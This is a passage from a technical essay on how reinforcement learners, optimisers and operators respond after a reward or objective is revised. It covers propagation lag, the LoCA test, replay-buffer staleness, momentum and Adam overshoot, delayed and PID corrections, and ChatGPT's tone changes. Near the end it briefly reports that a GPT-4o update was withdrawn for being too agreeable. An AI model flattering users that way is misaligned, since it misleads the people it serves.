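A *model-free* learner stores values or a policy but no record of where actions lead. Q-learning, the best-known example, updates the value of each action it takes by moving that value a fraction μ of the way to the Bellman target. With μ = 1, the first walk after the revision corrects the value at C. On that walk the agent updates B before C, using C's old value, so only the second walk corrects B. The correction reaches the fork on the fourth walk.

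With a more realistic step size of 0.1, the correction spreads back slowly. After ten walks, the value at C has moved 65% of the way to its new level, and the value at the fork has moved about 1%. The agent turns left 45 times before it switches. It would have switched after 11 if the fork had been directly at the exits, so each square in between adds about 11 walks.

Some model-free methods avoid this by giving every decision in a sequence credit for the final result, as GRPO does when it scores a language model's whole answer. The agent's choice at the fork would then also switch after 11 walks, but only if those walks start at the fork. An agent that starts every walk in C learns that the left exit gives a reward of 1, but still turns left when next placed at the fork.

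De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, measured the model-free response on a 9×9 grid where the goal switched between opposite corners every 300 episodes. Q-learning took about 256 episodes to adapt to the first switch. It failed to adapt to later ones before the goal moved again, because its schedule had cut random exploration to a minimum. Another version restored exploration and took larger learning steps whenever a statistical test detected a change, and it adapted in 136 to 175 episodes. An operator who announces the change could trigger the same response without the test, which missed one of two changes in a traffic-light simulation.

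A *model-based* learner stores a model that predicts the next state and the reward for each action, and computes values from the model by *planning*. Once the model has the new reward for the left exit, one backward pass through the corridor corrects every value. If the learner has to estimate that reward with a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls below 2 after 11 visits to the exit, wherever those visits started. If the operator can write the new reward into the model, the learner needs no visits.

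The *successor representation* lies between the two. It stores how often the agent expects to visit each state later, with discounting. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals might learn about several kinds of reward, gives the matrix form:

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

Here r lists the reward in each state, T holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy, and M holds the expected visits. From the fork, turning left brings 0.729 discounted visits to the left-hand C, and turning right brings 0.729 to the right-hand C. Multiplying these by the old rewards gives 2.916 for left and 1.458 for right. With the new rewards, left falls to 0.729 and right stays at 1.458. The learner can compute these new values without new walks or planning. *Successor features* extend this to large problems by counting features, such as "tests passed" or "files deleted", instead of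 individual states. The reward is then a weighted sum of features, and an operator revises it by changing the weights.

However, the expected visits depend on the policy that produced them. If we add a square before the fork and give it a side exit that pays 1, the agent takes that exit after the revision, even though going on and turning right is worth 1.312. The old policy always took the left exit after the fork, so the stored visits give going on a value of 0.656.

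*Generalised policy improvement* reduces the problem by storing the expected features of several policies. When the weights change, the agent values every action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced this method, and *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) states that the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best stored policy. If one of the stored policies turns right at the fork, the agent gets the 1.312. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) reports finding good policies for unseen tasks almost instantly, and extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

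### The LoCA test

In principle, then, a model-based agent should follow a revised reward almost at once. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised a test of whether real ones do. *Local Change Adaptation* (LoCA) borrows its logic from neuroscience experiments that distinguish planning from habit in people and animals. The environment has two goals far apart. At first, reaching T1 pays 4 and reaching T2 pays 2. The test has three phases:

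1. The agent trains across the whole environment until its estimates stop changing.
2. The experimenters cut the reward at T1 to 1 without telling the agent. Every episode now starts close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so the agent observes nothing else.
3. The agent trains across the whole environment again, with T1 still paying 1.

During the third phase, the experimenters regularly pause training to test the agent, starting it about midway between the goals. An agent that has worked out the consequences of the second phase heads for T2 from the first trial. The *LoCA regret* adds up the training steps in the third phase, weighting each by the share of trials in which the agent fails to reach T2 in time.

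| Task | Agent | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 25 × 4 squares | Q-learning (model-free) | 39.5 |
| Grid of 25 × 4 squares | Sarsa(λ) (model-free, credits earlier moves too) | 14.9 |
| Grid of 25 × 4 squares | Learned model, updating one value per step | 1.7 |
| Grid of 25 × 4 squares | Learned model, full planning | 0 |
| MountainCar with a second goal | Sarsa(λ) | 7.3 |
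| MountainCar with a second goal | MuZero, best setting | 2.2 |

The agent with full planning scored 0 even when it learned its model with a step size ten times smaller. The test therefore measures how far new information spreads, not how fast the agent collects it.

MuZero plans with a learned neural network model and had achieved record results on Atari games. It beat the model-free method here, but on a task this simple it should have scored close to 0. PlaNet, another deep model-based agent, couldn't learn the task in the first place, so van Seijen and colleagues gave it no score. They suspect that MuZero's training ties its predictions to its past behaviour. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in between, so a five-step prediction reflects the old policy. On the grid, regret was 1.7 for a model that predicted one step ahead, 24.9 for two steps and 34.8 for five.

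Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, made the test stricter by evaluating agents in the second phase, while they still train only near T1. Once agents can explore everywhere again, their scores also reflect ordinary relearning. An agent passes if it achieves close to the best possible return from starting points all over the environment. The researchers tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm observed through small camera images. Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt.

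### Stale data and forgetting

Wan and colleagues traced such failures to four causes. One is that multi-step predictions depend on the agent's old behaviour. Another is that planning updates only the current state's value, so training near T1 never changes the values elsewhere. They think this partly explains MuZero's result. In small grid tests, agents with either fault did worse than if they had ignored the change. These agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1.

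The other two causes concern the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which deep agents repeatedly retrain their models. A large buffer still contains thousands of visits to T1 that gave a reward of 4, so DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward there. With these stale records, both agents performed poorly even in the third phase, when they could explore everywhere. When the experimenters emptied the buffer at the change, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else, including the 2 at T2, because it no longer had data about them. Researchers call this tendency of neural networks to overwrite old knowledge *catastrophic forgetting*. A simpler agent with a linear model passed the test on MountainCar. Each observation affects only a few of the model's weights, so learning about T1 barely affects what it has learned about other places.

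Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found a remedy for deep agents. Their buffer discards the oldest record from the neighbourhood of the new one, whereas a standard full buffer discards its oldest record overall. New visits to T1 therefore replace old visits to T1 and leave the records of T2 alone. States count as neighbours if few actions separate them, as estimated by a network trained on early random movement. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from whole sequences, so for them the method keeps the old movements but blanks out the stale rewards. Both agents then passed the test. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, compared with about 2.5 when it used a large standard buffer.

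In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) made adaptation faster still by dividing the reward model. The agent groups states by their rewards and gives each group its own output. In these tests, the groups were T1, T2 and everything else. When a classifier flags an unfamiliar reward, the agent clears the data for that group and retrains only its output. The method also worked with noisy rewards and with slippery ground around T1. It suits LoCA particularly well because the revision changes exactly one group. It would have less of an advantage if the revision affected several groups, as a small penalty on every movement would.

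These successes are all on small tasks. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a goal. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds that passing a test of one local reward change doesn't show that a system can selectively revise outdated knowledge in general.

Emptying the buffer can help when the agent is free to revisit everything. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, changed the gravity in a simulation where DreamerV3, a later version of the same agent, controlled a walker. After gravity doubled, agents that kept all their old data averaged a return of 256 in the later part of the test, while agents that kept only the latest 10,000 steps averaged 459. After gravity rose by only 50%, the agents that kept all their data did better, averaging about 900 against 716, because much of the old experience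 was still accurate. Unlike a change in gravity, a revised reward leaves every recorded movement accurate, however large the revision, and makes only the recorded rewards out of date.

The same caution applies to measurements on real robots. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, trained a one-tenth-scale car in simulation and let it continue learning on a real track. Adapting to the real car took around 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes at 20 steps per second. After they put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip, adapting took about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes. They conclude that the time is proportional to the size of the change, but two measurements on one car are too few to establish this. Both changes altered the car's dynamics, so the system had to relearn its model of how the car moves.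 They left experiments with a changed reward to future work. If only the reward changed, the model of movement would stay valid, but their method would lose that benefit because it discards all data from before a change.

### How much computation an update can need

Even a system with a perfect model must still recompute its values when the reward changes. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied how long this takes when a problem keeps changing in the smallest possible ways. For a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove that keeping even an approximate value up to date can take time nearly proportional to S × A × H per change, averaged over a long sequence of changes. Recomputing everything from scratch may therefore be about as fast as updating.

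The proof relies on the *strong exponential time hypothesis*, a widely accepted but unproven assumption about logic puzzles with n yes-or-no variables. It holds that, as the clauses of a puzzle get longer, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take two large collections of sets, B and C. Under the hypothesis, deciding whether some C lies entirely inside some B, or all the overlaps are tiny, takes time close to the square of the number of sets.
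2. Build an environment in which the agent chooses a set B and lands on a random element of it. Only elements of the current C lead to a reward. Repeating the draw several times makes the difference between a full and a tiny overlap large.
3. Go through the sets C one by one, using a few small changes to switch elements on and off. After each round of changes, the best achievable value is high only if some B contains the current C.
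4. If each update were cheap, reading off these values would solve the set problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

Papadimitriou and Peng state the result for changes to rewards as well as transition probabilities, though the hard case in their proof changes the transitions. The limit holds even when the algorithm is told exactly what changed and has to update only the value of the starting state.

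The theorem guarantees only that some sequence of changes requires this much computation. In the corridor, a revision needed four recalculations, and any problem where few decisions lead to the changed reward needs similarly few. The average over a sequence also doesn't determine how much computation any single revision requires. The proof covers exact problems, not the neural networks that large systems use to approximate values, although Papadimitriou and Peng expect a similar result there.

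Adding an action is much easier to handle. The algorithm for this case takes time that depends on H and the permitted error ε, but not on the number of states. A new action can raise the best achievable value of a state but never lower it, and the algorithm passes a rise on to earlier states only when it exceeds ε/(4H). Since no value can exceed H, each state passes on at most 4H²/ε rises, however many actions the operator adds. The same method handles an increase in an existing action's reward, which affects the best value just as adding a copy of the action with the higher reward would. The hard sequences of changes are those that repeatedly raise and lower values, although maintaining a nearly exact optimum still takes a lot of computation even when actions are only added. These results concern computation, and a learner that doesn't know a new action's reward still has to explore it.

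### Keeping the objective apart from what the system has learned

Stale rewards and the slow spread of new ones both arise because the learner has mixed the old objective into its data, values or policy. Several designs keep the objective separate from these, and each removes a different part of the lag.

**Relabelling stored experience.** An operator can rescore old records with the new formula, as with Tab's past sessions. In the corridor, changing each recorded 4 to a 1 and replaying the moves backwards from C corrects the fork in four updates at μ = 1, with no new walks. In LoCA, an operator who knew the new formula could have filled in the rewards that local forgetting leaves blank. The operator doesn't have to wait for new data about behaviour the logs already cover, but training on the relabelled data still takes time. If the rewards depend on human judgement, people would have to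 give them again. Relabelling suits value-based learners better than policy-gradient ones, which need fresh data after each update.

An agent can first explore without a reward and learn what it can bring about. *Behavioural foundation models* do this with successor features. During training, they learn features φ of each state and a policy for every reward of the form φ(s)·z, where z is a list of weights. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the operator supplies a reward, the system finds z by linear regression on a sample of states and their rewards, then runs the policy it has already learned for that z.

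This removes nearly all the learning time, but it can leave a steady-state error. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that ordinary regression minimises the error over all states, so it may get the few high-reward states wrong and select a poor policy. The operator must also be able to compute the reward for the sampled states. If the reward can be learned only by trial, for example because it comes from users, the agent has to explore again. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as a bandit problem in which each arm is a whole policy. This should be quicker than learning behaviour from scratch, but the agent still has to wait for feedback.

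Many recommender systems predict how a user will react to each item and rank items by a weighted sum of the predictions, with weights the operator can adjust. Suppose a system predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a share for one video, and 15% and 1% for another. With weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a share, the first video scores 0.40 and the second 0.25. If the operator cuts the weight on shares to 1, the scores become 0.13 and 0.16, and the second video ranks higher from the next request because the system doesn't need to learn new predictions.

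The problem of spreading a new reward returns if the operator wants to reward something the system doesn't yet predict, such as whether users are still glad a week later that they watched. The company then has to collect data and train a new predictor. Predictions may also be poor for items that the system didn't show under the old weights. And a predicted click covers only the user's next reaction, whereas successor features add up everything expected to follow. New weights on immediate reactions may therefore miss slow effects on users' habits.

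A language model can read its objective as text at the start of each request. Editing that text changes the objective from the next request onward, without training or a new checkpoint, so operators also use prompt changes as emergency fixes. The operator still has to notice the problem and describe the wanted behaviour in words. The model follows the text only as well as it was trained to, so a strong trained habit can persist as a steady-state error.

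A prompt can also contain examples instead of instructions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that infers a person's reward function from their choices between pairs of answers, without changing its parameters. A reward model that works this way could follow new preferences as soon as it has a few examples. But the paper also proves that, for some people, the model's predictions stay wrong no matter how many choices it is given.

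A case with one feature illustrates the problem. Let θ be the strength of a person's preference, so that the person picks the favoured answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The transformer averages the choices, scored +1 for the favoured answer and −1 for the other, which gives tanh(θ/2). It then multiplies the average by a constant it learned in training. If everyone in training had a strength of 1, the right constant is 2.16. For a new person with a strength of 3, the average is 0.905, so the estimate is 1.96. The model then predicts the favoured answer 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95%. More examples make the average more precise but don't change the constant.

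Sun and colleagues remove this bias by adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. They call the limit on learning from choices alone fundamental. This seems too strong, because their proof covers a transformer with one simplified layer, and ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover θ given enough of them. A larger network might learn to do the same.

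Robots can adapt from examples in a similar way. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network that takes a few seconds of new experience and outputs a small correction to the robot's model of the world. In tests that varied the dynamics, the robot's body or the reward, this worked better than retraining by gradient descent. The method assumes that the new environment belongs to a family the network was trained on, so an operator would have to anticipate the kind of change, but not the exact change.

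## Overshoot and oscillation after a change of objective

A learner can also overshoot the new target, as in the invented Tab example, where the suggestion rate fell to 18% before settling near 22%. This can happen only when there are worse values on both sides of the best one. For example, a model that should show suggestions at 20% of pauses can easily show too few. Overshoot is impossible when the model should now always choose one action, because it can't choose that action more than 100% of the time.

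Plain gradient descent rarely overshoots. As in an LMS filter, each update near the best value multiplies the remaining error by 1 − μλ, where μ is the step size and λ is the *curvature*, the rate at which the gradient grows with distance from the best value. If μλ is below 1, the error shrinks without changing sign. If it is between 1 and 2, every update overshoots the best value, but the error still shrinks. At 1.5, for example, an error of 20 points becomes −10 and then 5. Above 2, every update overshoots and the error grows.

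Online learners normally take much smaller steps than this to limit noise. When they overshoot, the usual cause is a correction based on old information, which can come from the optimiser's memory, late measurements, an automatic controller or the operator's decisions.

### Momentum

Many training programs add *momentum*, a running sum of past gradients that fades by a factor β at each update:

new sum = β × old sum + gradient

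new parameters = old parameters − μ × new sum

The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* compares this to a weight on a spring. The sum acts as the weight's velocity, so the parameter is still moving when it reaches the target. Eliminating the sum from the two equations gives a rule for the error x alone:

x(t+1) = (1 + β − μλ) x(t) − β x(t−1)

Its solutions are built from powers rᵗ, where r² − (1 + β − μλ)r + β = 0. The roots become complex, and the error swings from side to side, once (1 + β − μλ)² falls below 4β. As the step size increases, this first happens when

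μλ > (1 − √β)²

For the common setting β = 0.9, the limit is about 0.0026, compared with 1 for plain gradient descent. The largest stable value of μλ rises from 2 to 2 + 2β, or 3.8. Momentum therefore allows larger steps before the learner diverges, but makes it overshoot at much smaller ones. The figures below assume that the learner had settled before the objective changed.

| Step size × curvature | Updates to get halfway, β = 0.9 | Updates to get halfway, no momentum but ten times the step | Overshoot with β = 0.9 |
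|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73 | 69 | none |
| 0.01 | 13 | 7 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 60% |

Once the error oscillates, each update multiplies the size of its swings by √β, whatever the step size. The swings halve about every 13 updates at β = 0.9 and about every 138 at β = 0.99.

For a single curvature, β = (1 − √(μλ))² gives the fastest response without oscillation. With μλ = 0.01, β is 0.81, and the error eventually shrinks by 10% per update instead of 1%. But a model has many curvatures and usually one β. After the objective changes, the model may overshoot in strongly curved directions when it has barely moved in weakly curved ones, so one kind of behaviour may change too much while another still follows the old objective.

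The first row of the table illustrates a result from Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016), *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*. They proved that for small steps, and β not too close to 1, momentum is equivalent to plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of μ/(1−β). The equivalence holds at every stage of learning, including the response to a change. At β = 0.9 the learner responds ten times as fast as it would without momentum, but has the noise of a step ten times as large. Momentum's well-known advantage applies when gradients are exact, and an online learner could get the same speedup by raising its step size.

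Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) prove a harsher result in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*. In the worst case, a learner with momentum fails to track the target for a period of order κ/(1−β) updates after each change, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For κ = 100 and β = 0.9, that is on the order of 1,000 updates. But the proof caps the step size in proportion to (1−β)², which is much stricter than the stability limit above, so the small steps may cause much of the delay. In their experiments on drifting regression problems and a small neural network, more momentum did make tracking worse.

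If the objective changes while the parameters are still moving, the momentum sum also carries them further in the old direction. At β = 0.9, this extra movement equals the distance they would have covered in nine more updates. Sahu and colleagues suggest clearing the sum when new gradients keep pointing against it, though they haven't analysed this rule. An operator who announces the change can clear the sum at that moment.

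### Adam's memory of old gradients

The optimiser Adam keeps two exponential moving averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a steady gradient moves a parameter by about one learning rate per update, whatever the gradient's scale. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the gradient average covers about the last ten updates and the squared average about the last 1,000. If gradients suddenly grow, the divisor stays too small for many updates, so the steps are too large.

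Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derive the size of this effect. If a gradient has long been constant and then becomes k times as large, the step after n updates is

[β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)]

times the usual size. For a tenfold increase, this gives 4.9 after ten updates, a peak of 5.2 after about 17, 3.1 after 100 and 1.25 after 1,000. In practice the gradient shrinks as the learner approaches its target, so the steps shrink sooner.

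A tenfold increase may also be too pessimistic. Ellis and colleagues treated each new batch of data in PPO training as a change of objective, and found that gradient size rose by only about 29% under Adam. By the formula, steps would be at most 27% too large. A revised reward could cause a bigger jump, particularly if long training had left the gradients small. In a saturated policy, the jump would come late, because gradients stay small until the probabilities start to move.

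Adam starts both averages at zero and compensates with a correction that depends on the number of updates so far. Ellis and colleagues' method, Adam-Rel, resets this count when the objective changes but keeps the averages. In the tenfold example, this cuts the step after ten updates from 4.9 times the usual size to 0.75 times. On ten Atari games with a value-based learner, Adam-Rel reached 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam and 23.5% for resetting both the count and the averages. With PPO, Adam-Rel beat Adam in 33 of 55 games.

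Since the gradients had grown so little, most of the gain probably came from a side effect Ellis and colleagues also describe. When gradients stay the same, resetting the count temporarily shrinks the steps, much like a schedule that lowers the learning rate. By their formula, steps fall to 15% of their usual size after ten updates and are still only 31% after 100. An operator who wanted a quick correction would find the learner unusually slow just after the revision.

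Resetting everything did badly in these tests partly because the changes came so often that Adam had little time to rebuild its averages. An operator who revises the reward every few weeks would lose only a small share of the training to rebuilding them. Experiments in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) suggest that the squared average matters more than the gradient average. The experiments used pairs of models with a common ancestor but different later training, and swapped one average at a time between them. Swapping the gradient averages barely changed how the models responded over the next ten updates. Swapping the squared averages reversed the difference between their responses, from +0.032 to −0.014, and resetting Adam nearly eliminated it.

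Language models trained by reinforcement learning may need Adam's running averages less. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports evidence that separate step sizes for each parameter matter less in this kind of training than when a language model learns from examples. Plain gradient descent, which the paper's title describes as "surprisingly strong" in this setting, has no squared average to go stale. If a model is trained with Adam, it seems a reasonable precaution to clear both averages at an announced change of objective, then take small steps while they rebuild. Many reinforcement-learning programs also cap the size of the gradient, which limits any surge.

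### Corrections based on late measurements

Suppose software adjusts a model's suggestion rate after every round, removing a fraction K of the error. The adjustment works at once, but the latest available measurement is one round old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−1)

The characteristic equation here is r² − r + K = 0. Its roots are complex when K exceeds 1/4, and their magnitude is then √K, so the oscillations grow when K exceeds 1. With K = 0.5, an error of 20 points becomes 10, then 0, −5, −5, −2.5 and 0. The error is zero after the second round, but the software is still responding to the 10 points it measured after the first, so it removes another 5 and overshoots by 25% of the initial error.

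| Share of the measured error removed each round | Overshoot | Rounds until the error stays within 5% of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 26 |
| 0.25 | none | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9 |
| 0.75 | 69% | 20 |
| 1 | 100% | never |

A short delay can help. At K = 0.25, the delayed system needs 7 rounds, compared with 11 without delay, because it responds to an older, larger error.

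Longer delays are easier to analyze in continuous time. If the error shrinks at a rate of g times its value τ hours earlier, a solution of the form e^(st) must satisfy s = −g·e^(−sτ). This equation has a real solution only if gτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37). If gτ is larger, the error oscillates, and if it exceeds π/2 (about 1.57), the oscillations grow. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) derives the same limits for training on out-of-date gradients, with step size times curvature in place of g.

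When a system corrects a fraction K of the measured error each round, using measurements d rounds old, it overshoots if K is above dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹. *At Stability's Edge* (2019) gives π/(2d+1) as the approximate limit of stability. With measurements ten rounds old, these limits are 3.5% and 15%. *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses a simpler sufficient condition for stability, K below 1/(2d), which allows corrections of up to 5%. Corrections between 3.5% and 5% would still overshoot but would not cause runaway oscillation. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the safe correction per round.

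### Reward weights that adjust automatically

An operator may prefer to set a limit, such as "users reject at most 10% of suggestions", instead of guessing how heavily to penalise rejections. Training then maximises the reward minus a *Lagrange multiplier* times the cost, and adjusts the multiplier as it goes:

new multiplier = old multiplier + K_I × (cost − limit)

The multiplier can't fall below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the limit. If the operator tightens the limit, the multiplier rises for as long as the cost is above the new limit. It therefore peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and starts to fall only after it has pushed the cost below the limit.

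Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as *integral control*, in which the correction is proportional to the accumulated past error. In the simplest case, with one parameter and a cost that rises in proportion to it, the distance x from the limit follows the equation of a weight on a spring:

x″ + a·x′ + K_I·x = 0

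The curvature of the reward provides the friction a, and the system oscillates when K_I exceeds a²/4. With a = 0.2 and K_I = 0.04, it overshoots by 16% after the limit changes. Adding K_P times the current violation to the multiplier raises the friction to a + K_P, and K_P = 0.2 is enough to remove the overshoot.

The proportional term of the full *PID* rule responds to the current violation, and the integral term to accumulated violations. The derivative term responds to increases in cost, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, they saw overshoot or oscillation in most environments. For a four-legged robot, adding a proportional term (K_P = 1) to the integral term (K_I = 0.01) damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried,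 and a derivative term removed overshoot that remained with the other two terms.

Raising K_I alone also made the oscillations smaller, which isn't obvious from the spring equation. The multiplier started at zero in these runs, so a higher K_I probably made it respond to the rising cost sooner. But at K_I = 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes, and the robot ended up with less reward.

Stooke and colleagues also found a problem for operators who rescale a reward. If all rewards become ten times larger, the multiplier must too, and the controller behaves as if its settings were ten times smaller. They fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. Learning then followed nearly the same course with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

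Later results are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after extensive tuning. On a simulated car task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th-percentile cost was 83 with PID and 64 without. *CSPO* (2026) points out that PID adds settings to tune. In tests with several limits at once, *LOCU* (2026) found PID relatively stable only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001. Stooke and colleagues had found it robust over a wide range, but with one limit at a time.

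*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) shows why positive momentum is a poor remedy for overshoot. As the cost approaches the limit, the proportional term lowers the multiplier, whereas momentum raises it more strongly and makes overshoot more likely. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a separate multiplier for each situation makes the problem worse, because a network that produces the multipliers can also penalise safe situations near dangerous ones.

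Researchers use the same multipliers to keep language models within safety limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method whose latest model converges. Some older guarantees cover only the average over a training run, which can satisfy the limit even while individual models swing from one side of it to the other. Operators deploy the latest model, so a guarantee for that model is more useful. In its usual form, an "optimistic" update adds the latest change in the violation to the violation itself, which amounts to proportional-integral control with K_P equal to K_I.

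### The operator as part of the loop

An operator who watches a model's behaviour and adjusts the reward weights by hand is doing manually what a multiplier does automatically. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for automatic multipliers have relied on two timescales, with the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. The policy then stays close to the best response to the current multiplier, so each adjustment responds to the real effect of earlier ones. However, the model may break the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect.

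A simple model shows how much slower the operator needs to be. Suppose a learner moves steadily towards the behaviour that the current reward favours, and a fraction ρ of the gap remains when the operator next looks. The operator then shifts the reward's target by a fraction K of the error still visible. From one revision to the next, the error follows

x(n+1) = (1 + ρ − (1−ρ)K) x(n) − ρ x(n−1)

This is the momentum equation with ρ in place of β and (1−ρ)K in place of μλ. The unfinished part of the learner's response acts as momentum in the operator's loop. To avoid oscillation, K must be at most (1−√ρ)/(1+√ρ). The table is for a learner that closes 10% of the gap per round.

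| Rounds between revisions | Gap remaining at the next revision | Largest correction without overshoot | Overshoot if the operator corrects the whole visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3% of the visible error | 60% |
| 7 | about 50% | 17% | 25% |
| 22 | 10% | 52% | 8% |
| 28 | 5% | 63% | about 5% |

Revising more often gains little speed. If the operator makes the largest correction that avoids overshoot, the error eventually shrinks by about 5% per round, however long the operator waits between revisions. Small, frequent corrections are then about as fast as large, rare ones, but large, frequent corrections overshoot.

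Control engineers call a minimum wait between changes a *dwell time*. If each revision moves the target by at most D and a fraction ρ of the gap remains after each wait, the error just before a revision never exceeds ρD/(1−ρ). To keep this error below 5% of D, the operator must wait until ρ is below 4.8%, which takes 29 rounds if each round closes 10% of the remaining gap. With five-hour rounds like Composer's, that is about six days. The 10% is invented, so an operator would have to measure the real figure from past revisions. With momentum, the required wait may be longer.

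Six days is too long to wait if the model is causing harm. The operator can shorten the wait by forecasting where behaviour will settle and basing the correction on that forecast instead of the current error. If the learner closes 10% of the gap per round, the forecast is the current level plus nine times the latest round's change. But this calculation also multiplies the measurement noise in that change by nine.

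### ChatGPT's changing tone

OpenAI's revisions of ChatGPT's personality can look like an operator overshooting. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable. It released GPT-5 on August 7 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025) and described it at launch as "less effusively agreeable", according to Dataconomy's *GPT 5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025). Many users found the new model cold. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because of feedback that it had felt too formal, in a post quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*.

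The revisions continued. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe most of the later ones:

| Date | Model | Change in tone |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | less agreeable, fewer emojis |
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5 | warmer and friendlier |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | warmer |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | more conversational |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | more measured and grounded |
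| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | fewer teaser-style phrases |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | more natural in everyday conversation |

The changes of direction in August and February are consistent with oscillation, and so is OpenAI's explanation of the March 3 update. OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January, but 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* reports that the company explained the March update by saying the model could come across as overbearing.

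However, slow learning can't explain the whole pattern. OpenAI described the January revision as a change to the system prompt, which takes effect without training, and said the August revision would take up to a day to roll out. Any damaging delay was in how long OpenAI took to notice and interpret users' reactions. The company also changed the underlying model several times, so the revisions weren't successive corrections to one learner.

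The revisions may concern more than one quantity. OpenAI said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy after the August change. If that is right, warmth and agreeableness are separate, and a model could have been too agreeable in April and too formal in August without overshooting on either.

Several other explanations could account for the complaints about GPT-5:

- Users had become attached to the old personality and might have objected to any change. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that they had "openly rebelled" at earlier ones.
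- The launch went badly. The system that chooses a model for each question broke for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced by Willison (2025).
- Answers were shorter and usage limits tighter, and some users suspected cost-cutting, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports.
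- The people who complained may not have been typical. Surge AI, a data company, published side-by-side comparisons in which some evaluators preferred GPT-5's more concise and less dramatic answers.

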